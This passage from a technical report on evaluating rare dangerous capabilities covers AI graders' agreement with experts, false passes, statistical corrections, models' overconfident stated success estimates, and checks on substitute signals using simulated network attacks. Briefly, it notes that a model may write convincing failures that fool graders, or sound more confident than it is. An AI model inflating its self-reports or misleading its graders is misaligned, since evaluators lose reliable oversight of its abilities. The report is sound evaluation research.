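| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |

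The four component marks average 2.0 and 1.75 out of 4, but the overall marks are at the bottom of their scale. The reviewers objected that the agents had used hand-picked or synthetic data and drawn conclusions that did not follow, and a flaw like that makes the rest of the paper worthless. An average can't reflect this, but a rubric could if failing an essential item capped the total. These agents would have scored high on a rubric made up only of engineering items.

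The evidence is limited because it covers only two papers and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. They repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold and saw most of the same failures. They plan to test newer models.

The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the same flaws as the human experts but listed the serious ones among minor complaints. The agents' own reviewer mostly returned "weak reject", which was milder than the experts' verdicts. Since both papers were poor, the study can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

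### How often graders agree

To check an AI grader, evaluators have experts grade the same work and count how often the two agree. The raw count misleads when one grade dominates. If 2% of runs succeed, a grader that fails every run agrees with the experts 98% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

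A kappa of 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, so the grader that fails everything gets 0.

Experts also disagree with each other, so a fair comparison needs to show both how often AI graders agree with experts and how often experts agree among themselves. GDPval and two recent benchmarks provide both figures. *BLUEX v2* (2026) covers written answers to Brazilian university entrance exams. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) is a Japanese version of HealthBench, in which graders check a model's medical advice against criteria written by physicians.

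| Work graded | Measure | Experts with each other | AI grader with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, 220 professional tasks | Agreement | 71% | 66% |
| *BLUEX v2*, 200 rubric items | Agreement | 94.5% | 87.0% and 89.5% |
| *BLUEX v2*, 200 rubric items | Kappa | 0.82 | 0.64 and 0.69 |
| *JHealthBench-L*, 52 English-language cases | F1 score | 0.73 | 0.67 |

In each case the AI grader agrees with experts somewhat less than the experts agree with each other. Other studies give similar figures. *LexRubric* (2026) reports 79.4% agreement with three legal experts and a kappa of 0.59, on 50 legal tasks answered by six models. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), an AI grader matched human experts on 23 of 32 GDPval comparisons (72%), but the sample is so small that the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 84%.

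How much experts agree depends on what they judge. *IMProofBench* (2025) had several mathematicians grade the same answers to 43 research-level questions, which gave 144 pairs of grades. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% on whether the logic contained errors and 68.9% on mathematical insight. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) argues that disagreement among physicians, who differ on about 22.5% of cases, is the main limit on HealthBench's AI grader, which has an F1 score of 0.71.

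AI graders seem to match experts better on averages over many outputs than on single grades. Luong and colleagues report correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 between their AI grader's marks and the experts' on two problem sets, but these correlations compare the average scores of 14 models. *Hyperagents* (2026) examined the same grader on individual proofs and found that it pushed intermediate work to the extremes. Of the proofs that experts had called almost correct, it marked 98 as fully correct and 27 as incorrect. This is a serious weakness for early warning, which depends on the intermediate grades.

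Agreement among AI graders is poor evidence that they are right. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five AI graders with three people. The correlation between AI and human scores was 88% as high as the correlation between different people's scores on a rubric for task quality, but 58% and 66% as high on two more subjective rubrics. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying the rubrics without human labels made AI graders agree more with one another but no more with people.

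### What changes a grade besides quality

Some of the errors are systematic. In pairwise comparisons, an AI grader's choice can depend on the order in which it reads the two answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed running each comparison in both orders and counting a win only if the same answer wins both times. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that length and style can also influence the grade.

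AI graders also recognise and favour their own writing. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), later work linked this to the grader's familiarity with the text, not only to its model family, so choosing a grader from another company may not remove the effect. When a grader and a tested model come from the same developer, *JHealthBench-L* also reports the model's rank under a second grader. Human graders can also be biased, even when the evaluator hides the models' names. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that their experts may have guessed which model wrote what, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

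AI grades also depend on how the rubric is written. *Agreement Without Alignment* cites research in which examples, added context and a separate request for each criterion tended to bring AI grades closer to human ones, while complicated rubrics had the opposite effect. An evaluator who changes the grader or its prompt between two model generations should therefore regrade the older outputs, because otherwise a change in grading can look like a change in ability.

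### Work beyond the grader's ability

A grader may be unable to judge work that it could not have done. The 2023 study found that AI graders misjudged answers to mathematics questions that they could not solve, and sometimes to basic problems that they could solve. It proposed having the grader first solve the problem separately, then giving it that solution as a reference for grading.

This doesn't help when the grader can't solve the problem, in which case it needs a reference solution from someone who can. Luong and colleagues gave their AI grader a reference solution and specific marking guidelines for every proof, but still based their main results on grades from human experts.

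The most worrying capability would be producing something new, for which no reference exists. Even experts judge such work unreliably. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which separate NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Kirgis and colleagues instead used reviewers who had spent months on the same question, but this takes an expert days per paper.

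### Rare successes and false passes

An AI grader's mistakes matter most when successes are rare. Suppose a grader passes 90% of true successes (its sensitivity) and fails 95% of true failures (its specificity), and the model's true success rate is 2%. In 1,000 runs there are 20 successes, of which the grader passes 18, and 980 failures, of which it wrongly passes 49. The measured success rate is therefore 67 in 1,000, or 6.7%, and 73% of the passes are false.

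reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

| True success rate | Rate the grader reports | Share of its passes that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 100% |
| 2% | 6.7% | 73% |
| 4% | 8.4% | 57% |
| 20% | 22.0% | 18% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 5% |

A grader that wrongly passes 5% of failed attempts gives a model that never succeeds a reported success rate of 5%. When the model's true rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the reported rate rises by only a quarter, so the grader overstates the model's ability and understates its relative improvement.

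Error rates vary a great deal between real graders. On short mathematical answers, the grader that Luong and colleagues built wrongly passed 1 of 275 incorrect answers and passed 517 of 525 correct ones. If 2% of answers were correct, it would pass 2.3%. The grader in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, was strict, wrongly failing 10.8% of all answers and wrongly passing only 0.9%. But those wrong passes were about 3% of the incorrect answers, so if 2% of answers were correct, it would pass 4.8%, and about two-thirds of those passes would be false. *BLUEX v2* describes its grader's slight leniency as preferable for ranking models, but leniency is the more damaging error when successes are rare.

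### Correcting for the grader's errors

If the error rates are known, an evaluator can reverse the calculation. Lee and colleagues recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 0.02.

The error rates come from a small sample that both experts and the AI grader have graded. If the AI grader passes 90 of the 100 outputs that the experts passed, its sensitivity is about 0.90. If it fails 95 of the 100 that the experts failed, its specificity is about 0.95. These rates are estimates, so they add uncertainty to the result.

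With 1,000 AI-graded runs and this sample of 200, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a standard error of 2.7 percentage points, which is larger than the 2% success rate being estimated. Almost 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity. Using their rule for dividing up the labels, with about ten expert-labelled failures for every labelled success, would lower the standard error to 2.1 points. If experts had graded 200 randomly chosen runs from the model, with no AI grader, the standard error would be 1.0 points. Lee and colleagues' analysis implies that, for the same number of labels, this grader's corrected grades beat expert grading alone only when the true success rate is between about 8% and 87%.

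When successes are rare, the AI grader can instead screen all 1,000 runs, with the experts reading only the 67 or so that it passed. They would find about 18 real successes, and dividing by the grader's sensitivity of 0.90 gives an estimate of 20 successes, or 2% of runs. The standard error is about 0.5 percentage points if the sensitivity is known. But measuring the sensitivity requires known successes, which are scarce when the model usually fails. Starace and colleagues tested their grader on attempts that people had written from scratch or adapted from the original authors' code, but an AI grader may treat human work differently from a model's.

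A grader's error rates can also change with the model that produced the work. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured the denominator of the correction formula, which is 0.85 in the example and 1 for a perfect grader. When Gemma 4 31B graded answers to biology questions from the MMLU-Pro exam, the denominator was 0.18 for answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. In one such comparison, applying the same error rates to both models gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model.

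A change in the grader's error rates between models could produce a false alarm or hide a real increase in capability. Suppose a new model still succeeds 2% of the time but writes more convincing failures, so the grader wrongly passes 8% of them instead of 5%. The reported rate rises to 9.6%, and a correction based on the old error rates gives 5.5% rather than 2%. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the error rates separately for each model before sharing them across models, which requires experts to label some of every new model's work.

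## Confidence the model states

Stated confidence is the probability of success that a model gives when asked. The model can give it before attempting the task, whereas a grader needs finished work. The method works through any API and doesn't require a known right answer. Because the model can give any number from 0 to 100, its confidence can differ between two tasks that it fails every time. This difference is useful only if the model tends to be more confident about tasks it is closer to solving.

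### From questions to tasks

Researchers first asked models for their confidence on single questions. In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans taught models to express uncertainty in words, and Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(IK), the "probability that I know", to measure whether a model could predict which questions it would answer correctly. In 2023, Tian and colleagues compared ways of asking for confidence. Single questions mostly test what a model knows, but an agent's success depends on a series of actions it may not have taken yet, so Kaddour and colleagues extended the idea to P(IS), the "probability that I succeed".

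An evaluator can ask for this probability before, during or after the task. Before the task, the model sees only the task description and perhaps the files it will work on. During the task, it also sees the trajectory so far. Afterwards, it sees the finished work. The evaluator can ask either the agent doing the work or a fresh copy of the model that only reads the record.

The evaluator then runs the task, checks the result and compares the model's estimates with the outcomes, using ECE for calibration and AUROC for discrimination. A simpler measure is overconfidence, the average estimate minus the success rate. If a model estimates an 80% chance of success on each of ten tasks and solves four, it is overconfident by 40 percentage points.

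### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. For each attempt, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. This agent could read and search the code but not see the test results. In one condition it reviewed the finished patch, and in another it had to look for bugs in the patch before giving its estimate.

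| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

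Every average in the table is far above the true rate. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 30%.

Confidence did not predict success any better after the agent saw the finished patch. The AUROC was slightly lower than before the work for all three models, although the differences could be due to chance. For Claude, the 95% intervals were 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the agent from the task's difficulty. In one task, on a web browser's dark-mode setting, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success before the work because it lacked the exact name of an internal setting. After reading a tidy patch, it estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

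The researchers also asked for estimates partway through each run:

| | Estimate at 25%, 50% and 75% of the run | AUROC at the same points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67%, 63%, 47% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87%, 80%, 67% | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58%, 37%, 17% | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

Confidence fell during 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's. The decline had little to do with the outcome, since the average estimates for successful and failed runs stayed within five points of each other throughout. Claude's estimates fell slightly further in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points). Claude's average estimate passed through the true success rate of 27% during the second half of the run, but its AUROC was then only about 0.52.

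Looking for bugs lowered the estimates, which reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52 per task. In one case, a plausible one-line patch failed. The ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer that looked for bugs found that another part of the program would still discard the new data, and gave it 25%.

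The prompt lowered GPT's estimates by 11 points for successful patches and 12 for failed ones, so it made the model more pessimistic but no better at telling them apart. It lowered Gemini's estimates by 5 points for successes and 18 for failures, and Claude's by 8 and 16. The prompt may have helped these two models tell successes from failures, but neither difference was statistically significant.

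### Recalibrating the estimates

The curve that Kaddour and colleagues used to correct GPT's estimates comes from a method called Platt scaling. A common form is:

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × s + b)))

The corrected log odds are a × s + b, where s is the logarithm of the stated odds and a and b are fitted. If a is 0.3 and b is −0.92, a stated 50% becomes 28%, 73% becomes 35% and 90% becomes 44%. The correction narrows the range because differences in the model's stated confidence were only weakly related to its accuracy.

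GPT's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.01 after recalibration, much better than the 0.30 it had when looking for bugs. However, the lower error mainly shows that the recalibration curve had fit the average success rate.

A curve fitted to one model may also fail on the next. Suppose a new model is more cautious, stating 50% confidence on average and solving 45% of the tasks. The curve above would convert its 50% to 28%, below the old model's 35%. The evaluator would record a loss of ability even though the success rate had risen by ten points.

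### Newer and larger models

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether more capable models judge their own abilities better, using Llama, GPT and Claude models on 1,140 short Python tasks. Each model estimated its chance of solving each task before attempting it. The researchers switched reasoning off, because a reasoning model could have solved the task in its hidden chain of thought before giving its estimate.

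Every model was overconfident, but most ranked the tasks better than chance. Newer and larger models did not in general rank them better. The Claude family was the exception. Its overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, and its AUROC appeared to improve, though most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

A second experiment tested whether a model's stated confidence is related to its decisions. Each model received nine offers of work in a row and could decline any of them. It earned $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve about half. All the models stayed overconfident, even after repeated failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 eventually accepted only about half of the offers, although its stated confidence fell much less. The models' choices were roughly rational given their stated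 probabilities and some aversion to risk. The stated probabilities, though too high, therefore seem to reflect something that also affects the models' decisions.

Barkan and colleagues also gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and asked for a new estimate of the chance of success after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became much less overconfident. For only four of the ten models, estimates made after finishing separated solved tasks from failed ones significantly better than estimates made after the first step. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

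The Sonnet models' confidence rose, whereas Kaddour and colleagues saw Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fall. The two studies used different models, and Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues questioned a separate reader. Either difference could explain the opposite findings, so an evaluator who compares two models should question both in exactly the same way.

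### How tools affect confidence

An agent's confidence also depends on the feedback it gets from its tools. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured the average confidence of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on questions it got wrong in all three set-ups: without tools, with tools after a change of prompt, and with tools after training to use them.

| Questions and tool | No tool | Tool, prompted | Tool, trained |
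|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, web search | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA, web search | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024, running code | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| MATH-500, running code | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to searches nearly always returning some text, whether or not it answers the question, while faulty code often produces an error message. The last column reflects the effects of both the tool and the training. Even with code, the model's average confidence in its wrong answers was at least 86%. The researchers did not test whether larger models respond to tools the same way.

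A model can be highly confident in its wrong answers and still be more confident in its right ones. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on long research questions, most of which required searching the web for obscure facts. The models stated their confidence at every step, and the confidence at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found for finished code. One likely reason for the difference is that the research questions often contain several clues that an agent can check its answer against, whereas an agent reviewing a patch can't run the hidden tests that decide whether the patch is correct.

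Li and colleagues found that no signal they tested had an average AUROC above 0.60 halfway through a run, and none reached 0.70 even 90% of the way through. Agents often abandoned one line of search for another, and did so at least once in 87% of runs on the benchmark BrowseComp. Confidence in an abandoned line is a poor guide to whether the final answer is correct. By the last step, confidence was 15 points above its earlier average in correct runs and 6 points below it in incorrect ones.

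### Run length and task difficulty

A model's stated confidence over a long run can predict failure without reflecting self-knowledge. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had GPT-5.1 and four other models report their confidence at every step, then combined each run's values into one score. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text simulation, one way of multiplying GPT-5.1's values together gave AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.96. Replacing the real values with random numbers still gave 0.92 to 0.94, and a score based only on the number of steps gave 0.96 to 0.99. Failed runs on this benchmark tend to be long, so anything that tracks length will predict failure.

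Asking a model for its confidence may also affect how well it does the task. Across five models and five benchmarks, the average success rate fell from 28.6% to 27.8% and then 27.0% as Matsnev asked agents to report and keep track of more kinds of uncertainty. With about 2,500 runs per method, a difference this small could be due to chance. An evaluator can avoid any such effect by asking a separate copy of the model, as Kaddour and colleagues did.

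A model can also score well by distinguishing easy tasks from hard ones, even if it can't predict whether the current attempt will succeed. Suppose a model solves task A in nine of ten attempts and task B in one of ten. If it states 90% for every attempt at A and 10% for every attempt at B, its AUROC over all 20 attempts is 0.90. Within either task its AUROC is 0.5, because every attempt gets the same number whether it succeeds or fails.

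### Training a model to predict its outcomes

Training can reward a model for accurate estimates as well as for success. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, let a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model make six attempts at each task, stating its confidence at every step. The outcome of an attempt then served as the label for all its steps. For a stated confidence c and an outcome Y of 1 or 0, the reward for the estimate was 1 − (c − Y)², so the penalty was the squared error. If the true chance of success is p, the expected penalty is:

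expected penalty = p × (1 − p) + (c − p)²

If a model states confidence c in an answer that has probability p of being correct, its expected squared-error penalty is p(1 − p) + (c − p)². The first term doesn't depend on c, and the second is zero only when c equals p, so an honest estimate gives the lowest expected penalty. When p is 20%, the expected penalty is 0.16 for stating 20% and 0.41 for stating 70%.

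On ALFWorld, training lowered the ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. The agent's success rate stayed near 20%. Much of the improvement came from the agent learning that it usually fails, since its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

Its ranking also improved. In the first three steps, the AUROC over all attempts rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Hathidara then separated the effect of task difficulty from the ability to recognise a good attempt. Between tasks, the AUROC rose from 0.83 to between 0.85 and 0.90, although only one version's gain was statistically significant. Between attempts at the same task, it was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no significant gain. The agent had learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail.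 In a second environment, TextWorld, training did improve the ranking of attempts at the same task in the first few steps, but the gain disappeared over the full run.

Evaluators who want to rank tasks by difficulty need the kind of knowledge that improved. But outcome labels can't teach a model to distinguish between tasks it always fails, because every label is zero. Training pushes the model's confidence on all these tasks towards zero, so the confidence scores rank them no better than pass/fail results do.

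Training for calibration can also reduce the ability being measured. When Xuan and colleagues added the full squared-error penalty to the reward for a right answer, Qwen2.5-3B's ECE on Natural Questions fell from 0.53 to 0.09, but its accuracy dropped from 43.1% to 22.3%. Under this reward, an answer with 0% confidence gets zero whether it is right or wrong, which weakens the incentive to answer correctly. A revised reward that is always higher for a right answer kept accuracy at 45.5%, but reduced ECE only to 0.30.

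### Agreement among samples

An evaluator can also infer confidence without asking for it, by sampling several answers and measuring how much they agree. Semantic entropy does this by meaning instead of wording. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes a typical procedure, in which the evaluator samples five answers and a second model decides which of them mean the same thing. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. If the groups contain shares p₁ to pₖ of the answers, then:

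semantic entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₖ log₂ pₖ)

Semantic entropy is zero when all the answers agree and rises as they spread out. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example in which a small model answers a multiple-choice question with D and assigns that token a probability of almost 1. Five samples give D, A, B, D and C, a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits, so resampling reveals uncertainty that the token probability does not.

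The entropy depends only on how the answers are spread and not on whether they are right. Here are four imaginary sets of five samples for a question whose right answer is B:

| Sampled answers | Success rate | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| B, B, B, B, B | 100% | 0 bits |
| D, D, D, D, D | 0% | 0 bits |
| D, D, D, D, B | 20% | 0.72 bits |
| D, A, B, D, C | 20% | 1.92 bits |

A model that always gives the same wrong answer looks as certain as one that is always right. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls this a self-consistent error, in which every sampled answer is wrong and means the same as the model's most probable answer. Such errors have the lowest possible entropy, so a method that treats high entropy as a warning can at best rank them level with right answers, which limits its AUROC on them to 0.5. Althoubi's *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*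 (2026) reports that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 on self-consistent errors and 0.88 on other errors. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* found an AUROC of only 0.58, because models often repeat the misconceptions with confidence.

Reasoning makes the problem worse. Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, on five benchmarks with reasoning switched on and off, eight times per question. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning, by a median of 13 percentage points. For the larger model on MATH-500, the chance rose from 30% to 49%. The models made fewer errors with reasoning, so their wrong answers came from a different set of questions. To account for this, he repeated the comparison on questions that both versions got wrong at least twice. Matches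 were again more likely with reasoning in nine comparisons, and the tenth had too few such questions.

*Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) points out that disagreement can also be misleading, because some questions have many adequate answers that differ in meaning. If a model is asked to name a French city and answers Lyon, Nice and Paris, its entropy is high although all three answers are correct. Agents often face such tasks, since two correct programs or two successful attacks may have little in common.

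Agreement between runs can help when each question has one short answer. Li and colleagues compared ten agreement measures, computed over eight runs per task, with the confidence a model stated at the end of a single run. Stated confidence ranked the runs better on both web-search benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a version of semantic entropy did slightly better but needed eight runs instead of one. But an evaluator who can check the answers will learn more by counting how many of the eight runs are correct.

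Agreement between different models is no more reliable. Before the work began, the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested predicted whether an attempt would succeed. They all made the same prediction in 87% of cases, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

### Ranking tasks and estimating success

Stated confidence is most useful for comparing tasks for a single model, with the same prompt and the question asked at the same point in each task. The evaluator first needs evidence that the model's confidence tends to be higher when it succeeds, from similar tasks that it sometimes solves and sometimes fails. An AUROC of 0.85 would justify some trust, but 0.55 would not. Stated confidence passed this test for final answers in web research but not for code patches.

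Stated confidence can reasonably be used to decide which tasks get more runs. Suppose a model has failed each of 50 tasks ten times, and the evaluator has 500 more runs to allocate. Spreading them evenly gives every task ten more attempts. Giving 50 to each of the ten tasks with the highest confidence offers a better chance of finding rare successes, if the ranking is at all accurate. If it isn't, the evaluator wastes some runs but still reports only successes that a program has checked. Keeping some runs for the low-confidence tasks would be sensible, in case the model's stated confidence is too low there.

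A model's stated confidence can't be used as its success rate. Gemini solved 22% of the same 100 tasks, but its average estimate of its chance of success was 99% before the work, 77% after it and 62% after looking for bugs. Gemini also gave higher estimates than GPT before and after the work, but solved fewer tasks. If a new model states higher confidence than its predecessor, it may therefore be more capable, or its training may only have made it sound more confident, even without deliberate misreporting.

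Recalibration can't remove this ambiguity for a dangerous task that the model has always failed, because fitting the curve requires some successes. An evaluator could fit the curve on easier tasks and apply it to the dangerous one, but would have to assume that the model is equally overconfident on both. If the curve converted a stated 60% to 31%, 100 failures in 100 runs would rule out any success rate above about 3% and show that the assumption was wrong. After only five failures in five runs, the 31% estimate would still look plausible, because a model with a 31% success rate fails five times in a row about 16% of the time.

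## Checking a substitute signal before relying on it

A hundred failed runs can expose a wrong estimate, but the estimate was meant to replace those runs. It is better to test a substitute signal beforehand, on models and tasks whose success rates the evaluator can measure. The right test depends on which of three claims the signal has to support:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| One model is more capable than another | Order several models by the signal and by measured success on the same tasks |
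| One task is harder than another for a given model | Order several tasks both ways for that model |
| The model succeeds with a certain probability | Compare each estimate with the share of repeated runs that succeed |

A signal can rank tasks or agents well and still predict their scores poorly. The Expert Completion Ratio, for example, ordered ten tasks fairly well but missed one task's success rate by 67 points. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found the same problem when predicting agents' results on eight benchmarks from a subset of the tasks. The predicted order stayed close to the true one in every test, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.96. But the share of score variation the predictions explained fell from 0.90 to 0.65 when the agents used a scaffold missing from the fitting data.

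Ranking tests are easy to pass by luck when there are few models. A meaningless signal puts three models in the right order one time in six, and five models one time in 120.

### Easier versions of the same task

When no model solves a task, the evaluator can build easier versions, measure both the signal and the success rate on each, and check whether the two agree. *RangeFactory* (2026), a tool that builds simulated networks for testing attack agents, offers two ways to vary difficulty. It measures success at successive depths of an attack that always starts from the same entry point, and it gives agents three levels of information. The fullest level, which names the vulnerable services and their known flaws, substantially raised the success of all four models tested.

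The most useful versions are those the model solves about half the time. Under the logistic curve used by METR and in item response theory, the information that one run gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and 0.01 at 1%, so one run at 50% gives about as much information as 25 runs at 1%. Ndzomga kept only tasks with past pass rates between 30% and 70%. This cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%, and the remaining tasks still ranked agents well.

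The dangerous task is far harder than the versions used to check the substitute signal, so the evaluator has to assume that the agreement found on those easier versions also holds for the hard one. This assumption is weakest when the easier versions leave out the step that makes the task hard. At least one easier version should keep that step and simplify everything else.

### Comparison with marginal answer likelihood

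On open-weight models, the evaluator can compare the substitute signal with the marginal answer likelihood, estimated by averaging the right answer's probability over many sampled chains of thought. The evaluator computes both on the same questions for models of several sizes. Questions with one short answer suit this test best.

Suppose four models have marginal likelihoods of success of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. In 20 runs, the first three will usually score zero. If a grader's average marks for their reasoning are 1.0, 1.8, 2.9 and 4.1 out of 7, the marks distinguish models that counting successes can't. If the marks stay at 1.0 until the fourth model, they show improvement no earlier than counting successes does. The evaluator should repeat the test on a second model family, in case the marks track the likelihood of success only in the first.

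For agent tasks, the evaluator can instead run a small open-weight model thousands of times and compare the signal with the measured success rate.

### Changing the prompt, scaffold and budget

A signal that ranks models should give much the same order when the evaluator rewords the prompt, swaps the scaffold or changes the budget. Even success rates often fail this test. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports results for three models on 15 tasks in four scaffolds. GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku 4.5 in one scaffold, tied with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 in another and came last in a third. But when the researchers reran one Sonnet configuration unchanged, its score rose from 73% to 87%. An evaluator therefore also needs to repeat identical runs to see how much of a change in ranking is due to chance.

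Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, separate these sources of error with a formula. Here V stands for a variance:

ranking reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/tasks + V(model × scaffold)/scaffolds + V(rest)/(tasks × scaffolds)]

V(model) measures lasting differences between models. V(model × scaffold) measures how far a model's advantage depends on the scaffold, and V(model × task) does the same for tasks. If V(model) is 1.0 and V(model × scaffold) is 0.5, reliability with one scaffold can't exceed 1/1.5, or 0.67, however many tasks the evaluator adds. Using four scaffolds raises that limit to 0.89.

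Hardy and colleagues applied this method to 22 agent benchmarks. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the underlying models. Adding any number of similar tasks would have raised reliability for the underlying models by at most about 0.10. This fits with Ndzomga's stable rankings, which also compared combinations of model and scaffold.

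*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends fixing or closely matching the scaffold when comparing models, and letting it vary when comparing complete agents. A shared scaffold may still suit one model better than another, so model comparisons should use at least two scaffolds.

Evaluators also cannot assume that scaffolds will matter less as models improve. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Jason Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on questions for AI assistants. When he excluded runs affected by a software fault, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder questions varied by 28 points between scaffolds, the most of any model. Counting those runs as failures reduced the gap to 14 points. Starace had predicted the opposite, that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. He switched reasoning off, and one scaffold had different tools from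 the others, so the gaps could be different in a normal set-up.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) recommends comparing budget limits on the same finished runs, as the cumulative success curve does, which removes luck from the comparison. The method can't show what would have happened above the original cap. DeepSeek v4 Pro, for example, gained nothing on Cybench from a budget above $0.80 per attempt, but its runs had a low cap, so they don't show that the model couldn't use more.

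### Scoring older models

The most direct test of early warning is to score several generations of older models, find the first that passed the full task, and check whether the signal had already risen in earlier models. The evaluator should also count false alarms, where the signal rose but no later model passed for a long time.

AISI's network attack, The Last Ones, is one such case. Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 of the 32 steps, came out in February 2026, about two months before Mythos Preview, the first model to complete all 32. An evaluator who had treated 16 steps as a warning would have had those two months to prepare. One case isn't enough to estimate how often such a warning would be right.

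Developers also need to measure the signal between releases, because the interval can be shorter than the gap between them. AISI found that the newer version of Mythos Preview also finished a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, in three of ten runs, and no model had finished it before.

Evaluators should give every model generation the same scaffold and budget. If someone published a solution after the older models' training ended, newer models may be recalling it. Evaluators should also save full trajectories so they can apply a new scoring method to a closed model after its owner retires it.

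### When the signals conflict

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on an invented hacking task with ten checkpoints and gets these results:

| Signal | Result |
|---|---|
| Complete runs | 0 of 20 succeed, so the upper limit is about 14% |
| Milestone estimate | 0.4% |
| Checkpoints reached | 60% |
| Stated confidence | 70% |

Only the stated confidence is inconsistent with the complete runs. Twenty failures in a row would happen about three times in 100 billion if the true success rate were 70%, and 92% of the time if it were 0.4%.

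The checkpoint score is the share of checkpoints reached across all runs, not a probability. Suppose a task has ten checkpoints, and all 20 runs reached checkpoint 5, ten reached checkpoint 6, six reached checkpoint 7, four reached checkpoint 8 and none went further. The score is 120 of 200 checkpoints, or 60%, but 50 of those 60 points come from the first five checkpoints, which every run passes, and the model only starts to have difficulty at checkpoint 6.

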